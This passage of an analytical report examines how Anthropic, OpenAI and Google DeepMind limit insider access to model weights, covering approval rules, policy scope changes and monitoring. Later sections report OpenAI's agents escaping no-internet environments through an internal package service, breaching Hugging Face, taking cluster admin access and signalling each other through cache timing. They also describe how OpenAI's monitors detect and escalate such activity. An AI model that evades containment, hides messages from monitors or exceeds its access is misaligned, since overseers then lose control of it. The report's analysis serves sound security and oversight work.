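| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; scope widened |

The late project was a small-scale trial of isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase so that the same people could work on the broader list of improvements. It also wrote that it now doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might already exist. In an October update, it disclosed that it had finished the project after building prototype environments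 and testing how much they slowed people down, but had not focused on the physical controls in the original plan.

In a change of direction, Anthropic also said in that update that it plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This may be possible even if isolated research is not, because running a finished model requires fewer tools that change than research does. Isolation would put a barrier between most staff and the copies of the weights that serve customers, but researchers' copies would stay where they are.

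Anthropic's prototype output check runs on its live systems and verifies that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It protects integrity rather than secrecy, since it could expose an insider who altered a model after training or swapped in another one. As part of this work, the company began signing all internal traffic that carries model text, which revealed one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic no longer routinely reviews a sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training, a check that might have caught tampering. It had found nothing this way that its existing reviews were not already catching, and it again found no problem when it recently repeated the check.

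In October Anthropic also added data-centre physical security and platform security to its list of improvements, because it is building its own data centres. These additions address the risk that someone could carry a drive out of the building. The target date is still July 2027.

### Central logs searched by AI

The "eyes on everything" goal is the most important one for insider access. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying conduct by people and AI systems. The policy also includes searching for training runs or data that conflict with Claude's constitution.

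This kind of search could catch misuse that an approval can't, because a second approver judges whether the stated reason is believable before the work starts, while a log records what the person then did. If an engineer asks for the weights to fix a bug and copies them to an unusual location, a system that compares the request with the log can raise an alarm even though the approval was valid. It can also look across months of requests that each seemed reasonable when a colleague approved them. This works only if every route to the weights is logged, and if the people being monitored can't edit the logs or the instructions of the AI that reads them.

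The policy lists achieving this state among the company's plans for when AI can automate AI research, which Anthropic thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. The roadmap goal for 1 January 2027 is only to be "moving toward" that state, so Anthropic could meet it with a system that still had large gaps.

Anthropic's internal monitoring had gaps in 2026. Its February Risk Report describes automatic monitoring of staff use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and monitoring of proposed code changes. The company published its next Risk Report in August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the blog ai.rud.is, the monitoring that reviews records after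 the event still didn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. The Risk Report also includes a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz listed among its notable disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had widened this monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the monitoring covers "most other forms" of staff use of frontier agents, beyond the high-risk testing and training covered first. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Because these controls target accidents, they may not stop an employee who tries to get around them. The monitoring covers what AI agents do for staff, not records of who opens the weights themselves. The May 2025 report covers those records only briefly,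 as monitoring of access to critical assets.

The August report shows why the use of a model needs controls separate from those on its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and the two-party rule did not apply because the contractors could use the model without access to its weights.

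### The missing numbers

Anthropic has disclosed, to one decimal place, the percentage of its staff who work on security, but not the number who can request the weights. As the earlier worked example showed, the two-party rule protects much less in a group of 1,000 than in one of 50, and Anthropic's disclosures are consistent with either size. Readers also can't use them to compare the company with RAND's SL3 caps on headcount.

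The May 2025 report also doesn't specify how long approved access lasts, whether the approver must come from another team, or how often approvers refuse. It's unclear whether the rule covers every copy of the weights, including unfinished versions saved during training. An approver who has never refused anyone adds little protection, so publishing the refusal rate would help outsiders judge the safeguard without identifying any employee.

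Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding some details. It redacts the public roadmap partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections to attackers, and a thief who knew the exact bandwidth limit would know how slowly to copy the weights. But Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with every full-time employee, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The redactions therefore hide nothing from a malicious full-time employee, though they do keep the details from outside attackers and from outsiders who want to judge the insider controls.

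The lack of a headcount matters more for models that Anthropic doesn't release. According to Axios, in August 2026 the company had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Customers can't use such a model, so anyone who wants its capabilities has to go through Anthropic's staff or systems. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic didn't expect to deploy another internal model, "Model 1", widely even inside the company. That limits who can use Model 1 but doesn't establish how many people have access.

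## Which insiders does Anthropic's protection claim leave out?

Anthropic makes a separate claim about how well its controls protect the weights. To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had to be "highly protected" against a list of attackers. Anthropic requires a second approver for everyone who handles the weights, but since 14 May 2025 it has not promised that this would stop a determined thief among the employees with the most access.

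### Insiders in the early versions of the policy

In the first version of the policy, effective September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to making theft of ASL-3 weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states. It counted industrial espionage as a non-state threat and excluded only about ten groups with state-level resources from that category. It did not exclude insiders. In an appendix, it committed to insider threat programmes "hardened to require multi-party controls" and to a security team that would test for insider threats. Employees would access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Anthropic also planned to log all internal use of ASL-3 models, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for abnormal activity.

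These were promises about particular controls, so someone with access to the company could have checked whether each one existed. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but replaced the list of controls with an outcome to achieve. It also specified which attackers the outcome covered.

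In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) excluded only one group of insiders, those who are "highly sophisticated" and "state-compromised", and promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk". "Internal employees" were in scope, alongside criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. The policy took effect in March 2025, and its changelog records no change to the insider wording since October.

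Read naturally, the claim covered an engineer with access who wanted to sell the weights to a competitor. But the word "most" allowed for exceptions. Most employees of an AI company never touch the weights, so controls could stop most insiders and still miss the few who do.

### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) rewrote that footnote. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from insiders who did "not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". It defined "sophisticated insider risk" as risk from insiders who had persistent access to those systems or "can request time-limited access" to them. The ASL-3 standard did not cover sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

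"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill. An expert hacker in the finance department is a basic insider, while a careless junior researcher with a one-hour access grant is a sophisticated one. The table applies the old and new wording to four people.

| Person | Access | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | None, and no work reason to ask for any | In scope | In scope |
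| Researcher with a temporary grant | Time-limited access to the weights | In scope, unless a highly sophisticated agent of a state | Out of scope |
| Infrastructure administrator | Persistent access to the servers that run the models | In scope, with the same exception | Out of scope |
| Cloud provider's executive | No grant from Anthropic, but authority over the people who run the servers | In scope as corporate espionage | Disputed |

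Even the recruiter's case isn't certain, because the two definitions overlap. A person who has no access now but could request it fits both. Anthropic's May 2025 security report described a procedure for any employee who needs the weights. If everyone able to file a request counts as someone who "can request" access, the exclusion could cover most of the company. Anthropic more likely meant people whose jobs make them eligible, but it didn't define eligibility.

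An administrator with access to systems that process weights is out of scope even if encryption prevents them from reading the weights, because the test is access to those systems. An administrator who runs only the permission software could be in scope as a basic insider, because that software doesn't process weights, even though they can give themselves or someone else access.

The insiders still covered are mostly those who would first have to break into a system they aren't allowed to use. Controls against them are still useful, since outsiders often start by taking over an ordinary employee's account. The claim no longer covers a researcher who decides to take the weights, but it does cover a criminal gang that hijacks a researcher's account, because the gang is an outside attacker.

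### Candour or a weaker promise?

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The ASL-3 standard for biological and similar weapons is meant for cases where large numbers of people get a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's refusals, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of stealing a model does not significantly affect the risk. The standard also applied to models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing weights.

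The reasoning works for a thief who keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but it works badly for one who publishes them. The number of possible thieves matters less if a single employee could give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic noted in its own policy that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would probably make it easy to remove the safeguards from released weights.

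There is a good case that the change was candid. Anthropic recorded it publicly, named the people it was leaving out and gave a reason that others could criticise. In version 2.1, Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk" without saying how anyone would measure that, and a company that doubts it can stop its most trusted engineers should not claim that it can. The footnote also did not remove any controls. Anthropic's security report later the same month described two-party approval for the same employees the claim now excluded. In the footnote, the company committed to strengthening its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels.

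However, the wider promise never applied to a model. During the seven months that promise was in force, all of Anthropic's models were under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 later in the month that version 2.2 took effect. On its updates page, Anthropic described the amendment as "a minor revision".

If Anthropic wasn't ready to meet the standard, the policy allowed it to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, or to restrict deployment until it was ready. Anthropic narrowed the standard instead, so it didn't have to do either.

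The argument that the promise weakened is the stronger of the two. Anthropic cited no new evidence in its explanation, and its point about jailbreaks would have been just as good in October 2024. Amending the footnote probably didn't make the weights easier to steal, but it made the policy a less reliable guide to what Anthropic would do when a commitment became hard to keep. For insiders with access, the change also moved the claim away from RAND's SL3, where protection against disgruntled employees begins, and towards SL2.

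### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Claude also runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Microsoft, a critic published an online post with a four-premise argument that Anthropic was violating its own standard. Two Anthropic staff members replied.

1. **Corporate espionage teams are in scope.** Version 2.2 lists them and makes no exception for teams at Anthropic's partners.
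2. **The partners hold the weights.** The critic inferred this from the many cloud regions in which customers can use Claude. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer didn't dispute it. He replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment, with no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners.
3. **A partner's espionage team could take them.** With a senior executive's support, the team could alter access records or redirect work to a machine it controlled, then read the weights from the machine's memory.
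4. **The policy does not exclude that team.** The critic argued that employees of another company are not Anthropic's "insiders". Nor did he think they belonged among the roughly ten non-state groups that version 2.2 excludes for their state-level resources, since the attack wouldn't need any previously unknown software flaw.

The third premise depends on engineering. One participant replied that physical access to a server doesn't give a person access to the data on it. Amazon designed its main server system so that none of its staff, whatever their privileges, can reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic's own paper on the subject described safeguards most data centres lack. Thiergart and colleagues later found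 that AI chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which partly supports him. Protection is well established against an administrator logging in, but not against a skilled team that can open the machine.

The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year at about 6%, and others pointed out that it would be a serious crime. But he argued that Anthropic had promised protection against types of attacker, whatever their motives, and that these three companies had more reason than most to want a rival's weights.

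Anthropic's main reply concerned the fourth premise. The deputy security chief said the May 2025 amendment addressed the concern. His colleague said the scenario was out of scope, citing a US government definition of insider threats that he read as covering anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. Security specialists commonly use the term this way, and Anthropic's May 2025 security report gives this reading some support, because in it the company required partners to protect against their own insiders. But the policy's wording better supports the critic's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", the changelog gives the small number of "employees" who could steal a model as the reason for the exclusion, and Anthropic dealt with partners in a separate requirement to document how models in their environments would meet the standard.

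### Fifty people or three thousand?

The critic estimated that the exclusion, read broadly, covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and others he had asked had understood it to cover perhaps 50 to 100. The second Anthropic employee gave no total, but he doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights and thought the exclusion would cover fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it.

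If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of being malicious, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one malicious person is about 5% among 50 people, 10% among 100, 86% among 2,000, and 95% among 3,000. The figures for the larger group overstate the danger, because most of its members would still have to defeat the server's protections. The calculation also shows how much Anthropic's explanation depended on the "relatively small number" of people.

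The two sides were partly counting different people as insiders. The Anthropic employee said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the footnote referred to systems that process weights, even after asking colleagues. His reading made the excluded group smaller but weakened the defence. A data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to open the weights no longer counts as a sophisticated insider on that reading. The manager's employer is therefore an ordinary corporate espionage threat, which Anthropic has to be highly protected against.

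The employee guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he was not personally confident of this. The critic answered that, under this interpretation, Anthropic was violating its policy. The employee replied that several of the critic's points seemed wrong to him, and that a theft by someone outside the standard's scope could still count as a security incident. In his last reply, the critic noted that they still disagreed about whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments. They never agreed on who counted as an insider, and Anthropic published no evidence about the partners' data centres that would settle how difficult it would be to get the weights out. Version 2.2 of the policy let Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, interpret unintended ambiguities, and the company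 said it would aim to clarify them in the next update.

### What version 3 changed

In its next update, in February 2026, Anthropic removed the disputed list of attackers in and out of scope, along with the footnote, and used the word "insider" without defining it. It no longer required itself to either show that it met a security standard or restrict deployment. It also said it could not commit to following its new industry-wide recommendations on its own.

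For models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, the industry recommendation is to guard against individuals and relatively small teams, and to take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights. The second Anthropic employee had described the real purpose of ASL-3 in similar terms, and a rival's espionage team does not fit that description well.

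The widest insider coverage in any version applies to models that can automate AI research. For those models, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for the possibility that someone secretly modifies a model. This would cover everyone the 2025 footnote excluded, including the chief executive, but it is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan at that level is to detect malicious insiders through the "eyes on everything" search of its records, and it does not promise to withstand them. Anthropic kept both passages in version 3.4, in July 2026.

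The industry recommendations would also not require companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime to treat one another as threats to their weights. If such a regime covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the other companies in it would not have to count espionage by these cloud providers' staff as a threat. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of the old requirement to document how models in a partner's data centre meet the security standard, though the Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts, including those with deployment partners, for consistency with the policy.

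## What has OpenAI said about securing its research systems and model weights?

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on 5 June 2024, covers the supercomputers on which the company trains its models. It is still the clearest public account of how OpenAI employees get access to model weights, and it appeared almost a year before Anthropic described its own procedure as current practice. OpenAI has published much more about security since then, but most of its newer rules limit AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), and few limit people.

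### The research infrastructure in June 2024

OpenAI trained its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and used Kubernetes to start and manage programs across large groups of machines. It wanted to protect unreleased weights and algorithmic secrets from theft while leaving researchers enough access to work efficiently.

OpenAI staff logged in through Microsoft's identity service, Azure Entra ID, which can detect unusual logins and run extra checks on sessions that look risky. Within Kubernetes, roles set what each account could do, and separate rules limited each program's privileges and network connections. Some riskier tasks also ran inside gVisor, which adds a barrier between a program and the machine it runs on. OpenAI kept passwords and similar secrets in a separate store that only authorised people and programs could read.

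The network blocked outgoing traffic by default, except to an approved list of internet addresses, which OpenAI kept short by using private connections. This layer is the strongest protection against a malicious employee, who passes the identity checks by logging in. But an approved list is a weaker control than RAND's cap on the volume of outgoing data. If one approved address accepts uploads, the list doesn't stop anyone from sending a whole model there, and OpenAI mentioned no limit on how much data could leave.

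OpenAI also limited its own engineers' ability to change the infrastructure. More than one person had to approve changes to the code that configures it. Automated checks enforced the expected settings each time a change was made, usually several times a day, so they would probably reset a network rule that an engineer had loosened by hand. OpenAI didn't say whether these protections also covered the rules on who may approve access to weights, which an insider would most want to change.

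### One researcher's request

OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to manage internal permissions. For example, a researcher who wants to test an unreleased model can search AccessManager for the storage that holds the model's weights. GPT-4 then suggests roles that would give access to that storage.

Least privilege often fails because employees who don't know the names of a company's many narrow roles request a broad one that is certain to work. If GPT-4 suggests a narrow role that fits, that role becomes easy to request. GPT-4 can't grant access itself. The researcher sees the suggestion before making the request, and other people review the request if the role's policy requires their approval. If the suggested role is too broad, the researcher has little reason to object, so the approvers have to notice.

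AccessManager sends the request to the approvers designated in the storage's policy. Policies can be strict or flexible, but OpenAI wrote that access to storage containing weights in the research environment "requires multi-party approval". It didn't specify how many people must approve, whether the researcher counts as one of the parties, or whether an approver can come from the researcher's team.

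Once they approve, the researcher can open the storage for a set period. The account then loses the permission unless the researcher renews it. The rules for renewal matter as much as the expiry date. As an illustration, suppose that 200 researchers are eligible and that each needs the weights for six separate weeks a year. If access ends after each of those weeks, the average number of people who hold it at any moment is

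200 × 6 × 7 / 365 ≈ 23.

Expiry could shrink the group worth attacking by a factor of almost nine, or leave it at 200 if everyone keeps renewing without a break. OpenAI did not say how long a grant lasts or what renewing one requires, and if renewal takes a single click, time-limited access is in practice standing access.

### What the June 2024 account leaves open

OpenAI stated the approval rule twice. In its description of AccessManager, it presented approval as a requirement, but it later listed approval among several measures that protections for weights "may include". The first statement is stronger evidence because it describes how a working system treats a particular kind of storage. Still, the "may" makes it harder to hold OpenAI to the rule. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* omitted "may" from its summary and reported the measures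 as facts.

OpenAI also allows exceptions. It wrote that research needs flexibility, and that in some cases it is "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls", meaning substitute safeguards such as closer monitoring. OpenAI presented exceptions as part of a sensible design, while Anthropic, which later acknowledged its own, listed them as something to reduce. Neither company disclosed how many it had, and outsiders can't tell whether a researcher who found the approval rule too slow could have obtained an exception to it.

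OpenAI deliberately withheld its detection methods. This is reasonable, but once a malicious employee has a valid approval, the main defences left are detection and the block on outgoing traffic, and outsiders know almost nothing about how detection works.

OpenAI's June 2024 account covers only its research environment. Weights also have to be on the servers that answer ChatGPT's users, as OpenAI had pointed out a month earlier. The June 2024 rule is for research storage, so it doesn't establish whether engineers who maintain those servers also need approval.

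OpenAI did not disclose how many people could request access to the weights. It also did not cover staff use of internal models, which doesn't require access to the storage that holds the weights.

OpenAI reported that its own testers and an outside consultancy, which it did not name, had tried to break into its research environment. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) names the security firm SpecterOps as OpenAI's partner for continuing simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. These tests are better evidence of security than a written policy, but OpenAI published no results and didn't say whether any test started from an ordinary employee's account.

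### Six proposals for future infrastructure

In May 2024, a month before it described its existing controls, OpenAI proposed six measures for protecting future advanced AI in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The document starts from the problem that weights are useful only while people can reach the machines that run them. They therefore can't be kept off the internet permanently, as some other valuable secrets can, such as the master keys behind secure websites.

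OpenAI's most technical proposal is confidential computing, the chip-level protection that RAND's experts also favoured. It would encrypt the weights so that only authorised chips could read them, which means a storage administrator who copied the file could not use it without those chips. It would do less to stop a researcher whose job is to run code on them. OpenAI called the technology nascent and warned that similar protection on ordinary processors had had flaws.

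OpenAI also made a proposal about cloud providers, whose staff were at the centre of the later dispute over Anthropic's policy. It wrote that unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians must not be able to reach the weights, nor must anyone who steals their credentials or corrupts them. It also wanted the most sensitive AI systems to be able to work offline. OpenAI considered "airgap", the usual term for a system with no connection to other networks, too vague for AI services that need managers and users.

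For data centres, OpenAI proposed two-person rules, round-the-clock monitoring and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. It also suggested research on remote "kill switches" that would isolate a site or wipe its data after a break-in. It cited the threat from insiders as the reason for these controls. The other three proposals were AI-specific audit standards, the use of AI in cyber defence, and enough redundancy that the failure of one control would not expose the weights.

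OpenAI said all six measures needed research, investment and commitment, and gave no dates for them. They are plans, although the company said it was already building and investing toward them. In March 2025 it listed access controls, security monitoring and cryptographic protection among the practices for Stargate, its data-centre project, but again gave no details that anyone could check.

### Tighter rules for staff in 2025

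In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security with information "tenting", biometric entry checks and offline systems. Under tenting, only people admitted to a project can see its details or discuss it. Of OpenAI's reported staff rules, tenting bears most directly on research secrets. Biometric checks stop people from entering with a colleague's badge, but not from misusing their own access. Keeping systems offline prevents data from being sent out over the internet, though it does not by itself prevent copying to a portable drive.

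These details come from a newspaper, so outsiders have no written policy to compare with later versions. They also don't know how many projects had tents or who could admit people to them.

In the same year, OpenAI laid off some members of its insider risk team, which protected proprietary information, including model weights. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports that the company confirmed the layoffs and said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. OpenAI published no figures that would show whether the reorganisation strengthened its insider risk programme.

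OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) lists "insider-risk programs" as a safeguard, along with access controls, egress controls and monitoring. The company did not explain who runs the programmes, whom they cover or what happens when they find a problem.

OpenAI made its broadest promise that year about overseeing people with access to foreign governments. In a paper on security for countries that want to host its technology, it pledged "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and said nobody would gain access "without our direct approval". This is a strong rule for a partner's staff because it leaves the decision with OpenAI. Anthropic has said only that partners must apply equivalent controls.

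The promise adds little control over OpenAI's own staff. It requires only the company's approval, which one manager could give alone, and it does not limit how many people can be approved or how long they keep access. The paper names insider threats as a risk but does not mention multi-party approval or expiring access, the two strongest features of AccessManager.

### What OpenAI put in its legal framework

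California's SB 53 and the EU code later required a more formal statement. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its longer EU framework. It covers weights, software interfaces to the weights, and insiders separately.

OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. Only authorised staff can use interfaces to the models' parameters, and OpenAI regularly reviews and rate-limits their access. It also screens and trains employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity.

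The rate limit wasn't in the June 2024 blog post, and it resembles RAND's cap on output. OpenAI didn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft through the interface would take. The framework is weaker than the post on approval and expiry. The post required multi-party approval for access to storage holding weights, but the framework mentions it only as an example in brackets, and its security section doesn't mention that access expires.

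OpenAI made its most precise statement about staff access before SB 53 existed, and its later, less precise statement has legal consequences. The change fits the incentive to be vague that the law creates. It doesn't show that OpenAI loosened its practice, because a framework for regulators is a summary, and AccessManager may work as it did in 2024 or better.

The framework also covers little about how staff use internal models. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal ones, but the internal cases concern models that get around human oversight, not staff who misuse models. Some of the general controls might catch an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a crime, but OpenAI does not address that case directly.

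OpenAI's older and better-known safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws. It reaches Critical if it can do this across many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release, so crossing that threshold can change how staff work long before customers see the model. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

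### How AI agents got past the network controls

The rewrite followed a failure of the kind of controls OpenAI had described in 2024. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents escaped from environments that were supposed to have no internet access.

Programs in those environments could install software packages through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that did have an internet connection. On 26 May 2026 an agent made Artifactory send a request to an outside address. Agents later used such connections to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters and reached secrets for its cloud systems.

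The block on outgoing traffic was therefore only as strong as the least secure service allowed through it. A sufficiently skilled employee could have tried the same method, probably starting with more permissions than an agent in a test environment.

The incident also gave outsiders their first real evidence about the detection methods that OpenAI had kept secret. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the full extent of the activity came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised connection. One internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that behaviour was. The comparison with a human thief is imperfect because OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of model behaviour to all training and testing runs. The incident does show that a warning sign noticed by one team can fail to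 reach the people who decide what to do.

### The prototype that OpenAI encrypted

An unreleased research prototype drove most of the attack. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the model was for internal use only and that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". In August it described this as quarantining the weights. These statements are the closest OpenAI has come to explaining who may use a particular internal model.

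OpenAI did not specify what kind of encryption it applied to the model. According to the governance framework, OpenAI already encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit between machines. This protects against a stolen disk, but the storage system normally decrypts the data for anyone who has permission to read it. If OpenAI added a separate key that only a few people hold, most researchers could no longer open the model even if they kept their old permissions. If it only switched on ordinary storage encryption, most of the protection came from restricting access, and research prototypes had previously been less protected than the framework suggests.

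OpenAI also did not disclose how many researchers could use the prototype before July, who can still decrypt it, or how many people would have to agree to bring it back. OpenAI imposed the limits in response to what the model had done, so they are not evidence that other internal models have similar limits.

### New rules for agents and new rules for people

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a more powerful model that was not involved in the attack. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Most of the announcements that followed concern how models behave, but a few measures could also limit what staff can do.

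| 2026 | Could limit what staff can reach | Limits AI agents and programs |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Prototype encrypted and closed to research access | Prototype deactivated |
| 7 August | Stronger protection and encryption of weights for more capable models | Isolated test environments; fewer tools and connections; monitoring of all Astra agents |
| 18 August | Fewer standing privileges in the research environment | Stronger sandboxes; network isolation; wider monitoring |
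| 26 August | Further control of access to weights | More isolated sandboxes; restricted internet access; more computing power for monitoring |
| 1 September | No rule on which staff may use Astra | Safeguards against unauthorised actions, during development and after release |

OpenAI describes its measures for protecting weights only briefly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" without explaining what the company enhanced. On 26 August, OpenAI promised further controls on access to weights and described this work as under way, but its summary does not specify whether this means fewer people with access, shorter periods of access or more approvals.

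In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges. The expiring grants of 2024 had the same aim, so the change implies that some permanent permissions remained after two years of AccessManager. These may have belonged to software accounts instead of employees, but reducing them would still help because an insider can take over a software account.

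Monitoring agents could also catch some human misuse. The new system's automated detectors read a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

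From August the company required this monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, including outside training and evaluation. If an engineer told Astra to break into a rival's network, the detectors might pick up the same signs of unauthorised access as when a model acts on its own. The requirement would not cover an employee who asked for dangerous information in a conversation without tools.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if it took harmful actions by itself. OpenAI noted that the risk from the model's own actions applies to internal development as well as outside use. It didn't say the same about malicious people, although its staff work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public product. Its explanation of who would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities covers outside testers and customers but not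 employees.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reported that OpenAI also used its models to search company systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. In 2024, GPT-4 helped staff choose a narrow role when they requested access. Searching existing permissions can find mistakes that approvers missed, but someone still has to remove the access.

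### Offline training and the November statements

After another pause in September, OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, presented this as a way to contain models. Agents work with stored copies of web pages instead of live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that OpenAI's test agents still found ways to escape their virtual machines. Agents also sent one another messages by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added monitoring to spot models that try to collaborate.

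An offline training environment also makes it harder for people to steal model weights, because a researcher working inside it can't send them directly over the internet either. The restriction resembles OpenAI's 2024 proposal for sensitive systems that work offline, though OpenAI imposed it because of its agents. The company plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify more internet access, so any protection against insiders could end when OpenAI trusts its models more, even if it has no more reason to trust its staff.

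On 2 November, OpenAI announced its next internal security sprint, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems will use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reported that OpenAI had earlier asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI will also pay outside researchers up to four times as much for critical findings. Testing by an outside firm is useful, but the sprint is still planned, and its value for assessing insider access depends on whether the testers can act as malicious employees.

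OpenAI gave reporters its most direct recent answer about staff access. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, described broad internal access to research details through a shared code store. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store does not contain model weights. This suggests that weights are better protected than other research, but it is the company's own description and omits how many people can open the separate stores.

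OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats staff use of models as a separate stage between research and release. For internal use, OpenAI emphasises testing whether a model behaves as intended and monitoring it closely. It places protection against misuse under external release, as it did when describing the risks of Astra in September.

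## What has Google DeepMind said about one person's access to model weights?

In May 2024, Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, published a document proposing limits on any single person's ability to open model weights. OpenAI described its approval rule a month later. Google DeepMind has since revised the document three times, and the latest version mentions the idea only in a footnote, as an example of how Google might protect models that substantially speed up AI research. None of the four versions states that Google requires a second person's approval for access to Gemini's weights.

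Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm. It also describes protections for models that reach them. Google DeepMind dates the framework's four versions to 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The April version was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

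### The "lockdown" level of May 2024

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used Google's own security levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 2 was called "Lockdown of unilateral access". Unilateral access means one person can reach the weights without anyone else's agreement.

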